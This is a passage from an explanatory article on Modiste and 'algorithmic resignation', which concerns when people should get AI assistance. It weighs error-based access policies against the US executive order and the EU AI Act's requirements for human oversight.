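Bhatt developed the wider idea with Holli Sargeant, of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, in the 2023 preprint *When Should Algorithms Resign?* In the 2024 talk *Algorithmic Resignation*, Bhatt defines the term as "the deliberate and informed disengagement from AI assistance in certain scenarios". The aim is to build rules about when to use an AI system into the system itself. Bhatt names economic efficiency, reputation and legal compliance as benefits, and presents Modiste as a way to learn who should have access to what.

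Only some of the examples in the talk fit Modiste. At a school, science students get ChatGPT for arts subjects and arts students get it for science, a rule of the kind Modiste could learn from the students' mistakes. At a law firm, a paralegal has full access to ChatGPT and an associate has none because of internal policy, not their error rates. At a hospital, a senior doctor has full access to a diagnostic system, while a junior doctor faces friction because working through a case is a chance to learn.

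In the hospital example, the junior doctor may well gain the most accuracy from the system's help. A policy that minimized expected loss would then give them more of that help, the opposite of what Bhatt proposes. Appropriate access in this broader sense depends on training, liability and professional rules as well as accuracy. Someone has to decide how to balance these and express that decision as a loss function before Modiste can apply it.

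### What the law asks for

The phrase "effective and appropriate use" comes from the 2023 US executive order, where it described the purpose of guidance that the White House budget office was to write on federal agencies' own use of AI. The order provided for selective access by discouraging agencies from banning generative AI outright and directing them to limit access to particular services according to risk. It did not call for varying access according to each employee's mistakes. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before AAAI published the paper.

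The paper also cites the European Parliament's June 2023 amendments to the draft EU AI Act, which became law in 2024. The final Act requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to understand its limits, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, and decide in any particular situation not to use it or to disregard its output.

Modiste and the Act both address overreliance, but the Act lets the person overseeing a system choose not to use it, whereas in Modiste a policy makes that choice for them. According to Harvard's engineering school, SEAS, Buçinca argues that rules of this kind are based on the assumption that adding a human will reduce errors, and that poorly designed interaction can undermine human oversight. This is a good reason to design support carefully, and adaptive support may be part of the solution, but it doesn't follow that a system satisfies the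 law when it withholds information from the person responsible.

A workplace version of Modiste could itself count as a high-risk system. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes AI that monitors and evaluates workers' performance, and Modiste works by recording each person's mistakes. Whether the law would apply might depend on how an employer used those records. It would be easier to reconcile the Act with a design that recommends working alone, gives its reason and still lets the person open the model's answer than with one that locks the answer away.
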